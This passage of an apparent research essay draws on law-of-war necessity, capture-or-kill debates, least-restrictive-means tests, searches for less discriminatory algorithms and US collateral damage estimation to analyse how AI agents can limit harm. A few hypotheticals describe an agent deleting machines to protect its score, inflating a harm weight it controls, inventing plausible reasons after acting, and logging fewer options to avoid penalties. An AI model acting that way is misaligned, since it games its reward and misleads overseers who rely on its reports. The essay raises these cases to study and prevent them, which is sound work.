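Lazar finds the third reading in Article 57(3) of the Protocol, which requires commanders to choose the objective less dangerous to civilians only when both objectives offer a similar military advantage. He imagines twenty elite fighters in a block of flats with fifty civilians. Artillery would probably kill all the fighters and many of the civilians, while snipers would spare the civilians but let a few fighters escape. If the advantages are not similar, the wording permits the artillery no matter how many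 more civilians it kills, as long as the harm is not excessive. Strictly, the example is a choice of method, which Article 57(2) governs with the looser word "feasible", but a choice between two targets could raise the same problem. Lazar would read "feasible" in the marginal sense and rewrite Article 57(3) to match.

Lazar judges necessity by what a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would have believed. If a hidden button under the desk would have raised a barrier, but the defender had no way of knowing about it, shooting was still necessary. This standard is stricter than the Hostage tribunal's, which accepted an honest belief. Lazar leaves open when evidence counts as available. For an agent that can read a manual or list a server's users in a second, available evidence should include whatever the agent could have looked up with little effort.

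The fourth, marginal reading overlaps with proportionality, because doing nothing is usually one of the alternatives. If an agent can deliver scrap paper only by breaking an irreplaceable antique, the breakage is necessary on the third reading. It is unnecessary on the fourth, because leaving the paper undelivered does less harm and loses almost nothing. Lazar concludes that a necessary act is always proportionate if at least one option is proportionate.

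An option can pass the necessity test and fail the proportionality test when every option does too much harm. Lazar describes a defender who faces a broken wrist and is standing on a pressure pad. If he keeps his foot there, a dart will kill the attacker. If he lifts it, another dart will put her in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot passes the necessity test because it does less harm, but a year in hospital is out of proportion to a broken wrist. An agent could meet a similar case halfway through moving a database, when stopping and continuing would both lose data. It should compare its options before it starts, while doing nothing is still harmless.

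These results favour defining a task-required effect as one the agent is justified in causing. "Must cause" corresponds to the second reading, which can leave an agent idle whenever some harmless option has a faint chance of working. Like the strict exemption, it also fails to exclude effects that are indispensable but far too harmful. Under the looser definition, justified losses should still be recorded as harm. This includes the booking lost in restarting one server, just as lawful civilian deaths still count as incidental harm.

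The looser definition also needs a value for v, and an agent rewarded for finishing its task has a reason to set it high. Lazar acknowledges that unscrupulous people could distort open-ended comparisons in their own favour, but he would rather argue about the right weights than adopt an artificial rule. His approach may suit commanders who have to defend their decisions to others, but an agent may make thousands of small choices that nobody reviews. Its principal should set v, or at least cap it, before the work begins.

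### Capture or kill

The four readings do not settle whose harm h should count. In the law of armed conflict, h leaves out most harm to enemy fighters. An army may generally kill them at any time, even when they are asleep, unless they have surrendered or their wounds have put them out of action. It may not use weapons or methods that cause unnecessary suffering. Since 2009, lawyers have disputed whether soldiers must capture a fighter when capture would work just as well as killing.

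The dispute began with Section IX of the guidance the International Committee of the Red Cross published that year. Under Section IX, force against a lawful human target must not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. The guidance cited a maxim of Jean Pictet, a former vice-president of the organisation, that soldiers should not wound an enemy they can capture, or kill one they can put out of action by wounding.

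The draft had already divided the roughly forty experts who met in Geneva in February 2008. Melzer (2008), in *Fifth Expert Meeting on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, records three main objections. Critics said the subject was outside the group's task and the proposed standard had no legal basis. They also said that if the Red Cross could add the restrictive side of necessity to the written rules, others could add the permissive side, which would bring back Kriegsräson. The organisers answered that the treaties specify whom an army may attack but leave the degree of force partly open, so the principle fills a gap without overriding any rule. This is a fair answer to the comparison with Kriegsräson, which did override rules, but it assumes that the permission to attack leaves a gap to fill.

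*The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (Goodman, 2013) defends a narrower duty not to kill a fighter when soldiers could capture or wound him just as easily without endangering themselves. Goodman argues that the Protocol's ban on unnecessary suffering forbids manifestly unnecessary killing. In one of his examples, soldiers find an enemy commander in the shower, unaware of them and easy to seize, and shoot him in the head. In another, a platoon with time to spare drops grenades down a well where a fighter is trapped with a handgun but no food and no rope. Goodman's position is the third reading, with the soldiers' safety counted as part of effectiveness.

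In *Targeted Capture* (*Harvard International Law Journal*, 2018), Greenawalt derives the duty from military necessity. He argues that lethal force must offer some real expectation of military advantage over capture. He also proposes a "right reason" requirement, under which an army may not prefer killing for reasons unrelated to military advantage, such as retribution or the wish to avoid a trial. One of Goodman's examples illustrates this requirement well. Planners conclude that capturing a man would be militarily easier than killing him, but they try to kill him because holding him would harm diplomatic relations.

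Corn and colleagues reject any such duty. They argue that the law permits attacks on enemy fighters because of their status, whatever threat each one poses at that moment, until they surrender, are captured or are incapacitated. In support, they point out that even the Protocol, which they regard as the most humanitarian treaty on the subject, contains no duty to use the least harmful means. They add that soldiers under fire need simple rules, and that armies train them to fire at the centre of the body without hesitating because hesitation puts their own side at risk. Greenawalt reports that the American manual on the law of war also rejects the duty, although since 2011 American officials have expressed a policy preference for capture in counterterrorism operations when feasible.

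Kleffner (2012), in *Section IX of the ICRC Interpretive Guidance on Direct Participation in Hostilities*, asks whether the duty is part of existing law. He raises two difficulties for an argument based on the ban on unnecessary suffering. States were unsure what "methods" of warfare meant when they extended the ban to cover them as well as weapons, and the Red Cross's own study of customary law illustrates the ban only with weapons. Goodman counts Kleffner among the critics of Section IX and replies to them as a group that they have overlooked much of the evidence.

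The critics have the stronger position on existing law, because no treaty states the duty and a major military power denies it. Their practical argument is weaker against Goodman's examples. The platoon at the well has plenty of time, and nobody on its side is in danger.

### Testing the required effects

An AI agent has even less excuse than the platoon, because it does not risk its life by pausing and can often compare several commands before running one. A file that the principal wants removed also has no status comparable to an enemy soldier's, so there is no reason to disregard all harm to it.

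Suppose the company that wants four test machines shut down gives the job to an agent. The agent can stop the machines, which keeps their disks, or delete them. Neither choice affects a fifth machine, so a criterion that counted only side effects would score both at zero, and the agent might delete the machines because that takes one fewer command. The company would then be unable to recover a log from one of them if it needed it later. Under a version of Pictet's maxim, the agent would stop a machine rather than delete it when stopping is enough. If the task were to erase a customer's data at the customer's request, archiving would not achieve the objective, so the maxim would allow deletion.

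Counting required effects doesn't have to recreate the problem of the twenty boxes. Both routes move all twenty, so the harm from moving them cancels out when the robot compares the routes, and it distorts only the comparison with doing nothing. A designer could therefore count required effects when the agent chooses how to do the task, and leave out the unavoidable part when it decides whether to do the task at all. Leaving that part out assumes the principal understood what the task would destroy, so an agent should check before it does something drastic that the instructions mention only in passing.

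Greenawalt's "right reason" requirement also applies here. Suppose the agent deletes the test machines because stopped machines would keep triggering a warning that lowers its score. The deletion protects the agent's score but helps the company no more than stopping the machines would. Investigators can seldom rerun an attack to learn why a commander chose to kill, but a developer can run the agent again on a copy of the system with the warning switched off. If the agent stops the machines instead of deleting them, the warning was probably why it deleted them the first time.

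## Looking for a less harmful way

Suppose an agent has to free 100 gigabytes on a company's shared server by six o'clock. Deleting an old project folder would take a minute. Compressing the folder would keep the files, but it would take three hours and might free only 97 gigabytes. Whether the agent may delete the folder depends on how well an alternative has to work, how much extra time and effort the agent has to spend, who must propose alternatives and show that they fail, and how long the search must last. Legal systems that look for a less harmful way face the same four questions and answer them differently.

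### How well the alternative must work

Under German constitutional law, a measure counts as unnecessary only if another one would achieve the aim equally well and restrict the right less. In 1980 the Federal Constitutional Court applied this test to a ban on selling certain puffed-rice sweets that shoppers could mistake for chocolate. The ban failed the test because a label would prevent the mistake equally well and restrict sellers less.

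Often nobody knows whether two measures would work equally well, and the court then leaves legislators room for judgement. In 1994 it reviewed the criminal penalties for cannabis offences. Critics argued that lifting the ban would protect people better, by separating cannabis users from the sellers of harder drugs. Experts were divided, so the court accepted the legislature's choice. If an alternative works almost as well and does far less harm, German courts consider it only at the final stage, when they weigh harm against gain. The Israeli judges did the same with the route of the separation barrier.

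Canada's test comes from *R v. Oakes*, which its Supreme Court decided in 1986. Police had found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil. The statute presumed that anyone caught with illegal drugs was trafficking in them unless he could prove otherwise. The court held that a law limiting a right must serve a pressing aim, have a rational connection to that aim and impair the right "as little as possible", and that its effects must be in proportion to the aim. The presumption failed the second requirement because a small amount of a drug is poor evidence of an intention to sell it, so the judges never had to compare the presumption with a milder rule.

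Later judges had to make such comparisons, and they loosened the wording. In *RJR-MacDonald* (1995), tobacco companies challenged a near-total ban on tobacco advertising. The milder alternatives included banning only "lifestyle" advertisements, or only those aimed at young people. The court said a law passes if it falls within a range of reasonable alternatives, even if a judge can think of one that fits the aim better. The government still lost, because it had offered no evidence that a partial ban would work less well and had refused to disclose its own study of the alternatives.

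The Canadian court also accepts alternatives that work slightly less well. In *Hutterian Brethren* (2009), members of a religious colony in Alberta objected to having their photographs on their driving licences and proposed licences without photographs, marked as not valid for identification. The majority said that an alternative need not achieve the aim exactly as well, as long as it achieves it "in a real and substantial manner". It still rejected the proposal, because each missing photograph would leave a gap in the database that Alberta used to detect people applying under false names.

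Under the German standard, the agent could disregard compression if it would free only 97 gigabytes. Compression would probably count as an alternative under the Canadian standard, unless something on the server needed the remaining three gigabytes.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow a member to restrict trade where this is "necessary" to protect human, animal or plant life or health. The WTO Appellate Body's *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007) concerned Brazil's ban on importing retreaded tyres, which are worn tyres with a new tread. They wear out sooner than new ones, and piles of waste tyres can catch fire, leak toxic substances and help to spread dengue and malaria. The European Communities, as the European Union was then called at the WTO, proposed a series of alternatives that would restrict trade less. An alternative had to contribute as much to the aim as the ban did, at the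 level of protection Brazil had chosen, which was to reduce the risks as far as possible. Every proposal failed:

| Alternative | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Encourage the retreading of tyres already in Brazil, or enforce existing import and collection rules better | These measures were already part of Brazil's policy and worked alongside the ban |
| Bury waste tyres in landfills | Unstable ground, toxic leaks, fires and mosquitoes |
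| Stockpile them | The tyres remain, with some risk of fire and pests |
| Burn them in cement kilns | Possible toxic emissions, and the best controls were expensive |
| Recycle the material | High costs, so only a limited number of tyres could be treated |

The first row matters for agents too. If compressing files and deleting temporary ones would each free 50 gigabytes, neither alone might free enough space to replace deleting the folder, but together they would. An agent that tests alternatives one at a time would miss that combination. In Brazil's case, the first panel of judges considered the proposals together and found that even combined they would not safely eliminate the risks.

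### What cost the actor must bear

A less harmful alternative may work but be too burdensome. The law of armed conflict requires only feasible precautions, which treaties on particular weapons define as those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances of the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Gillard explains that the duty to take precautions covers every attack, but that what is feasible differs between a strike planned in advance and one decided in the heat of battle. It also varies with the attacker's resources, so a force with drones and guided bombs may have to do more than one without them.

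For much of its 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet, out of reach of most air defences. Flying lower would have let crews see their targets better but put them at greater risk. The committee that reviewed the campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor found nothing inherently unlawful in flying high. But it said that crews who struck a convoy near Djakovica, which included many refugees, could have benefited from a closer look early on. It saw no recklessness that would support criminal charges. A precaution may therefore be worth taking even when nobody would be punished for omitting it.

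Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, on choosing between targets, seems to leave less room for considering the burden on the attacker. The usual example is a railway. If cutting the line in open country would stop supplies about as well as bombing a station in a town, the attacker must cut the line. In practice the burden still matters, because the duty applies only "when a choice is possible", and an attacker hardly has a choice if its aircraft cannot reach the open stretch of line.

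Trade law has a similar limit. According to the Appellate Body, an alternative is not "reasonably available" if it exists only in theory or would impose an undue burden, such as prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties. A country's capacity to carry out the alternative can matter, much as an army's resources do.

Under the Religious Land Use and Institutionalized Persons Act of 2000, an American law that protects prisoners' religious rights, a government may have to spend money in its own operations to avoid burdening religious exercise. In a 2015 prison case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that costs and limited resources are relevant, but that cost alone is not an absolute defence.

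None of these rules specifies how much extra time or effort an agent should spend to avoid harm. The amount should rise with the harm it would prevent. Spending three hours on compression is reasonable to save the only copy of a finished project, but not to save a folder of temporary files. A fixed limit, such as ten extra minutes per task, would be too low for the project and too high for the temporary files.

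### Who must propose alternatives, and who must disprove them

American courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding standard, to some laws, such as those that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which for speech means that no less restrictive alternative would serve that interest. In *United States v. Playboy* (2000), the law required cable companies either to scramble sexual channels completely or to show them only late at night, because imperfect scrambling let children see fragments. A less restrictive alternative was to block the channels in any household that asked. Fewer than 1 in 200 subscribers had asked, but the government could not show that blocking would fail if companies advertised it properly, so the Supreme Court struck down the law.

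The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 created a similar test for burdens on religious exercise, and the Religious Land Use and Institutionalized Persons Act of 2000 extended it to prisoners. In *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to an Arkansas prison's ban on beards. Gregory Holt, a Muslim prisoner, had asked to grow a half-inch beard. He first had to prove that his belief was sincere and that the ban substantially burdened it. The prison system then had to prove that refusing him was the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest.

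The prison gave two reasons, and the court rejected both because milder measures were available. The prison feared that prisoners would hide razors, drugs or phone cards in their beards. The court answered that guards could search a beard as they already searched hair and clothing, or have the prisoner run a comb through it. The prison also feared that a prisoner could change his appearance by shaving, and the court answered that the prison could photograph him with and without the beard. The prison objected that a man working in the fields might shave, swap identity cards with another prisoner and enter a restricted area. The court was unpersuaded, because prisoners could just as easily shave off the moustaches that the rules allowed.

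The prison's case was also weaker because most states and the federal government allowed half-inch beards, and Arkansas itself allowed quarter-inch ones for medical reasons. The lower courts thought they had to defer to the officials, although one judge called the idea of hiding anything in Holt's beard "almost preposterous". The Supreme Court unanimously held that respecting officials' expertise does not mean simply taking their word.

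Sotomayor added that officials have to answer the alternatives that the challenger raises. They need not refute every conceivable alternative or prove that they considered the challenger's at any particular time.

WTO cases divide the burden of proof in a similar way. The country defending a measure must show that it is necessary, but need not begin by proving that no alternative exists. The complaining country proposes alternatives, and the measure stands if the defender shows that each one either falls short of its chosen level of protection or is not reasonably available.

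In war, no opponent proposes milder methods to the attacker in advance, so Article 57 requires the attacker to look for them. If the case later reaches a criminal court, however, the prosecution must prove the crime, and a less harmful method that nobody thought of may never come up.

An AI agent's position is closer to the attacker's than to the prison's. The owner of the old project folder usually doesn't know that the agent is about to delete it, and so cannot suggest compressing it instead. The agent can see the files, the free space and the available commands, so it makes sense for it to search for alternatives first. A second reviewer, human or automated, could then propose others, as Holt did, and the agent would have to answer them with evidence. The agent should record its answers before it acts, because a language model can write a plausible reason afterwards for almost anything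 it has done. This requirement is stricter than Sotomayor's rule.

### Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

American discrimination law includes a version of this search that researchers have formalized mathematically. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a person can challenge a policy that disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. For instance, a rejected loan applicant first shows that a lender approves women less often than men. The lender may reply that its credit model serves a legitimate purpose, such as predicting who will repay. The applicant can still win by producing an alternative that serves the purpose equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

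Such alternatives are often available because training involves chance. Retraining the same kind of model on a different random sample of the data may produce one that is just as accurate but approves different people. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about 4 million models on income, employment and mortgage data. The approval gaps often varied by about 20 percentage points between models, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5 points.

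*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that the traditional burden of proof has worked badly here, because rejected applicants are in a poor position to find alternatives and firms have had little incentive to look. It proposes that firms have a duty to make a reasonable search.

That proposal does not specify what counts as an alternative. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove that someone who has the data can nearly always construct a model that looks better. As long as no two applicants are identical, a rule can be perfectly accurate on one dataset and have no approval gap between groups on another. Suppose the lender has old records showing who repaid and a list of people who applied after the model went into use. The rule approves everyone in the old records who repaid, rejects everyone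 who did not, and approves everyone on the new list. It is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no approval gap on the new list, but no lender could use it because it approves every new applicant.

This absurd rule differs only in degree from a complex model that has memorised its data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative by how it can reasonably be expected to perform on new people. Its projected accuracy must be at least as high as the original's, and its projected gap significantly smaller. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group separately. It also develops a statistical test of whether such an alternative exists, since a regulator has only a finite sample.

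Firms might reply that accuracy makes the gap unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues calculate when this is true. They score a model's usefulness as

U = TPR − λ · FPR

where TPR is the share of good borrowers it approves, FPR is the share of bad borrowers it approves, and λ is the weight on the second kind of error. Suppose λ is 1 and there are two groups of 500 applicants. In the first group 300 would repay, and in the second 200 would. A perfect model scores 1, but it approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other. To close the gap, the lender must turn down 100 good borrowers in the first group, approve 100 bad ones in the second, or do some of each. Any of these lowers the score to 0.8.

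For any model that scores 0.8 or less, then, some rule with no gap scores at least as well. A model that approves 80% of good borrowers and 30% of bad ones scores 0.5, so its owner cannot claim that a gap is mathematically unavoidable. But the rule with no gap may be impossible to build in practice, because it could require knowing in advance who will repay.

Finding the best rule is also NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But Laufer and colleagues show that an efficient method can get as close to the smallest gap as the firm likes, provided the firm has full information about the population. If the law ignores improvements below some minimum size, a firm that gets close enough is legally safe.

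They also tried a simple search on two public datasets, training up to 100 similar models and choosing the one with the smallest gap on a separate set of data. On the larger dataset, which records incomes, the gap shrank for every type of model, by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points on people whose data the search had not used. For random forests, usefulness also rose. On a small German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

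Even on the income data, the search often did not choose the best of the random forests it tried. When the researchers retrained on resampled data, the chosen forest had the smallest gap on new people in only 37% of trials. A firm that searches honestly will therefore sometimes reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for this. Similarly, if a reviewer penalises an agent whenever its log contains a rejected option that would have done less harm, developers will have a reason to train agents that log fewer options.

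### How long to search

Courts rarely say when a search for a less harmful alternative has lasted long enough, and American regulators have changed their position on how much more an alternative may cost. As Hays and colleagues recount, the federal housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative. In 2023 it said that an alternative does not fail merely because it costs somewhat more.

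Hays and colleagues turn the question into a stopping rule. Let c be the cost of training one more model and b the value of reducing the gap by one unit. The firm may stop when the expected reduction from the next model is no more than c/b. It cannot know that expected reduction, but it can calculate an upper limit. If the best of t models so far has a gap of u, then

expected reduction ≤ u · p, where p = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

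p is an upper bound on the chance that the next model beats the best so far, and δ is the accepted risk that this bound is wrong. The formula multiplies p by u because the gap can shrink by at most its full size.

Suppose the best model so far has a gap of 10 percentage points and δ is 5%. After 10 models, the expected reduction in the gap from training one more is at most 4.4 points. This limit falls to 1.1 points after 60 models and 0.1 after 1,000. If training a model costs $100 and the firm values each point at $1,000, it should continue as long as the limit is above 0.1. If no model improves on the 10-point gap, the firm should therefore train just under 1,000 models.

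The limit is conservative, so in the experiments the rule typically continued for tens of models longer than it needed to, and even longer on the mortgage data. The true benefit of another model had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. The extra training hardly mattered because each model cost about $0.00004 to train, but it would matter for larger models. A court can also use the rule in reverse to calculate how little a firm that stopped early must have valued a smaller gap.

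The guarantee covers only further attempts of the same kind. It assumes that the firm draws each model independently from a fixed training process, so it does not cover what a different dataset or a new question on the application form might achieve. An agent could apply a similar rule to plans, generating them until the next is unlikely to do much less harm. But if it generates only plans that use commands on the server, it will never consider asking the folder's owner, however many plans it generates. Before counting plans, it should therefore consider a few different kinds of option, such as asking someone, waiting, or using a method it can undo.

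### Imagined alternatives and convenient aims

Critics of the least-restrictive-means test, including Justice Harry Blackmun in 1979, say that any judge with some imagination can think of something slightly less drastic in almost any case. The rule that approves every new applicant shows that algorithms have the same problem. A challenger who has the data and faces no limit on complexity can produce an alternative that looks better than almost any model.

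The complaint is much weaker when somebody already uses the alternative. Arkansas already searched hair and photographed prisoners whose appearance changed, and the law in *Playboy* already let households ask for blocking, so a court could easily see that these methods could work. But requiring a track record favours familiar methods over better ones that nobody has tried. An agent can often avoid this problem by testing an unfamiliar method on a copy. For example, it could compress a sample of the folder and see within minutes how much space that saves.

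The opposite objection is that an actor can define its aim so narrowly that only its chosen measure can achieve it. The European Communities raised this objection in the tyre case. If Brazil's aim is that waste tyres should never arise, no disposal method can achieve it, however safe. The Appellate Body replied that preventing waste suits the aim better than managing it, and that the disposal methods carried risks of their own. The second reply is stronger, because it would rule out landfills and kilns as alternatives even if the aim were only to protect people's health.

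Judges can resist such definitions. Brazil suggested that even a ban that made a marginal difference could be necessary, because it wanted to reduce the risks as far as possible. The Appellate Body disagreed and required a material contribution to that aim. In the beard case, Arkansas relied on the broad aim of prison safety, but the court asked how much safety the prison would gain by refusing to let this particular prisoner grow this particular beard.

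Judges can also ask whether the actor pursues its aim just as strictly in other situations. Arkansas let prisoners grow more than half an inch of hair on their heads, which could hide things more easily than a half-inch beard. A dissenting judge in *Hutterian Brethren* observed that more than 700,000 people in Alberta had no driving licence, so their faces were missing from the database too, while the colony had about 250 members. Brazil won on necessity but still lost its case, partly because it let in retreaded tyres from its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. The Appellate Body held that this exemption was unrelated to the ban's aim and made the ban unjustifiably discriminatory.

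### What to settle before the agent starts

Both objections become serious when the same party chooses the measure and sets the standard for judging it. An agent set on deleting the folder can rule out compression by insisting on freeing exactly 100 gigabytes. A reviewer angry about the lost files can claim that the agent should have found a method nobody had heard of. The principal can prevent both by answering the four questions before the agent generates any plans.

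The instructions for the shared server might define success as freeing at least 95 gigabytes by six o'clock, by any method. The agent would have to accept up to four extra hours and $20 in storage fees to save files that have no other copy, and up to five minutes to save files that anyone can recreate. It would have to consider at least one option it can undo and one that involves asking the owner, both alone and combined with other options. It could then stop looking once another plan is unlikely to save enough to justify the effort. If a reviewer names a specific alternative, the agent would have to use it unless it can show, with a test or a record, why that alternative would fail.

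Under these instructions, the agent should compress the folder if it starts by three o'clock. If it starts at five, compression will finish too late, so it should look at cheaper storage or ask the owner before it considers deletion. Few principals will write such detailed instructions for every task, so most of the figures must be defaults for a type of task or file. If the defaults do not cover a case, the agent should ask for a figure, because it could otherwise choose one that suits its plan.

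The principal must also decide what information a later review may use. Laufer and colleagues describe a firm that chooses between two models which look identical on the data it has. Once the chosen model is in use, the firm learns that the other would have had a smaller gap. They argue that a court should judge the firm's conduct by the data available when it chose, but that the newer data is a better guide to which model it should use from now on. Similarly, if an agent deletes a folder after a proper search for alternatives, and the company later learns that a backup tool could have moved it in seconds, the agent did nothing wrong. The tool should still go on the list of options for next time.

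## Estimating the harm that remains

Even the least harmful feasible attack usually poses some danger to civilians, and somebody has to predict how great it is. Commanders also need such predictions when choosing an attack, to compare the harm that different options would do. The US armed forces use a staged procedure called collateral damage estimation. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (December 2015), a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction that the Pentagon has released, sets out its rules. Later versions, the latest known from 2021, are not public, so current practice may differ in its details.

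The procedure draws on weapons tests, observations in combat and computer models. The Joint Chiefs warn analysts and commanders that it is not an exact science. They also require analysts to tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind any measures meant to reduce the harm.

### Five questions before an attack

Before attacking any target, the forces must answer five questions in this order:

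1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or hazards such as toxic chemicals within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

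The process stops if nobody has identified the target. The analyst who estimates the harm isn't responsible for identifying it and only confirms that someone else has. The third question is whether there is a less harmful way, and it comes before anyone estimates casualties. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* argues that the duty to take precautions protects civilians more in practice than the proportionality rule does, because weighing harm against military advantage is very subjective.

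### Five levels of analysis

Analysts answer the second, third and fourth questions by working through up to five levels. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area that extends a set distance from the target. If nothing protected lies inside the area, they record a "low" estimate and stop. Otherwise the estimate is "high", and they move to the next level, where they use more information and tighter restrictions to shrink the area. At level 5, they estimate how many people the attack would kill or injure inside the areas from levels 3 and 4.

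| Level | What the analysis considers | Risk allowed outside the hazard area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Under 10% chance of serious wounds |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons in general | Under 10% chance of serious wounds |
| 3 | One particular weapon and how the forces would deliver it | Under 10% chance of serious wounds |
| 4 | That weapon and the construction of nearby buildings | Under 1% structural damage |
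| 5 | The number of people likely to be present | Not applicable |

Suppose a school stands 150 metres from an ammunition depot, and the hazard areas at levels 1 to 4 extend 900, 400, 200 and 100 metres. (The real distances are not public.) The school lies inside the first three areas and outside the fourth, so the analyst records a low estimate at level 4. The commander may rely on that estimate only if the attack uses the weapon and method the analyst assumed. A target with a low estimate at level 1 carries no such restrictions. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that each added restriction can make the mission more likely to fail or put attacking forces at greater risk.

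The 10% threshold applies to a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. People can still get hurt when the estimate is low. If 20 people stood just outside the area and each faced almost a 10% chance of a serious wound, the attack would seriously wound nearly two of them on average, even though the estimate would be low.

Level 4 measures damage to buildings because it assumes that civilians are indoors, where the main danger is a collapsing structure. This assumption would fail if the school in the example were a public park. The park would still lie inside the level 3 area, so the analyst would have to go on to level 5 and count the people in it. The Joint Chiefs also concede that nobody has worked out the effects of debris thrown by a blast, although operations have shown that such debris is a significant danger.

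Part of each distance allows for inaccuracy. Let CE be the distance from the aiming point within which 90% of weapons land, and TLE the distance from the recorded position within which the target really lies 90% of the time. The method combines them as

total error = √(CE² + TLE²)

If CE is 6 metres and TLE is 8 metres, the total error is 10 metres rather than their sum of 14, because the two errors are unlikely to be large and in the same direction at once. The distance in the reference tables includes both this error and the reach of the weapon's effects, and the technical group that produces the tables rounds that distance up.

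Other rules favour caution. Analysts may ignore a building only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a house with no roof. They must treat people at the target as protected if they do not know whether those people are voluntary human shields. Some targets, including those that serve both soldiers and civilians, go to level 5 whatever the results at earlier levels.

### Counting expected casualties

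At level 5, the analyst starts with the floor area of each affected building and estimates what fraction of it lies inside the hazard area, to the nearest 5%. If a quarter of a 1,500-square-foot building is inside, the affected area is 1,500 × 0.25 = 375 square feet. The estimate for that building is then

expected casualties = (affected area ÷ 1,000) × occupants per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

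The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area whom the method expects the attack to kill or injure. It is either 1.0 or 0.25. For a neighbouring building, it is 1.0 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the hazard area, and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half. For people outdoors, it is always 1.0.

Suppose the hazard area covers part of a house, part of a block of flats, and all of an open-air market. The occupancy figures here are invented because the released instruction contains only a blank table for each region to fill in.

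| Place | Affected area (sq ft) | Occupants per 1,000 sq ft (day / night) | Casualty factor | Expected casualties (day / night) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1,500 × 0.25 = 375 | 2 / 8 | 0.25 | 0.19 / 0.75 |
| Flats | 4,000 × 0.50 = 2,000 | 3 / 6 | 1.0 | 6 / 12 |
| Market | 1,000 × 1.00 = 1,000 | 20 / 0 | 1.0 | 20 / 0 |

The analyst adds the figures for each time of day and rounds the total up to a whole number, which gives 27 casualties by day and 13 by night. The commander must refer the decision upward if the estimate is above the casualty cut-off value. If that value were 20, the estimate would count as low only for a night attack.

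Analysts can measure floor area fairly easily from an image, but occupancy is much harder to judge. They start with typical figures for each type of building and replace them with recent observations where they have any. If five times as many people as usual were sheltering in the flats that night, the estimate would be 61 instead of 13.

For the same reason, the estimates expire, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff call them "perishable". A casualty figure based on recent observation stays valid only while the forces keep the target identified and keep watching how civilians use the area. If the images are more than 90 days old, the analyst must warn the commander about the added risk. The Joint Chiefs' 2009 version set the same limit but extended it to 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed.

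### What the method leaves out

The method assumes that weapons work as designed and that crews deliver them as planned. It does not count people whose presence nobody can predict, such as those walking or driving past. It also leaves out secondary explosions, such as when a strike sets off a hidden weapons store. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that nobody can consistently measure or predict the damage these explosions cause.

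Tank guns, many aircraft cannon and the use of force in self-defence are exempt from the full procedure. When time is short, a soldier who directs air strikes from the ground, or the aircrew itself, can make a quicker estimate and report it verbally. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded version of the method that can increase the risk.

An American air strike in West Mosul, Iraq, in March 2017 involved several of these gaps. According to Defense Daily, the target was two snipers on the second floor of a building, and Iraqi troops were within 65 metres of it. The bomb killed the snipers but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Nobody had made even an informal estimate just before the strike, because the threat was urgent and earlier observation had suggested that few civilians were likely to be there. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance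 for two days. The officer who approved the strike did not know about the civilians, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused if he had.

A full estimate might not have prevented the deaths, because the method would have excluded the planted explosives, and its occupancy figure would have come from either the same faulty observations or a table of usual numbers. John Emery, a scholar who has written on the ethics of such predictions, still considers the deaths foreseeable. He told Defense Daily that the planners had assumed away a risk that should have been obvious from their own earlier assessments and the nature of urban fighting.

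### Aiming at the wrong people

A footnote to the first question in the instruction states that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, by law professor Gregory McNeal, came to a similar conclusion. It found that civilian casualties occurred in less than 1% of pre-planned operations that followed the method. Of those incidents, 70% resulted from a failure to identify the target correctly and 22% from weapon malfunctions. In the other 8%, fewer than 8 in every 10,000 operations, a commander had knowingly accepted civilian casualties in exchange for the expected military advantage.

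McNeal's *Guest Post*, a summary for the law blog Lawfare, uses an example to show why accurate predictions about weapons don't prevent these mistakes. Planners may know that a bomb will kill everyone in the first and second rooms of a building and nobody in the third. They may then choose a smaller bomb to spare the second room as well. If the fighters have moved to the third room and civilians have moved into the first, the planners will kill the civilians even though they calculated the damage correctly.

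The casualty estimate also leaves out civilians whom analysts mistake for fighters, because they are counted as part of the target. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Azmat Khan (2021) describes a 2016 strike on what American forces took for three Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. The forces reported killing 85 fighters, but they had bombed houses where farming families were sheltering, and more than 120 villagers died.

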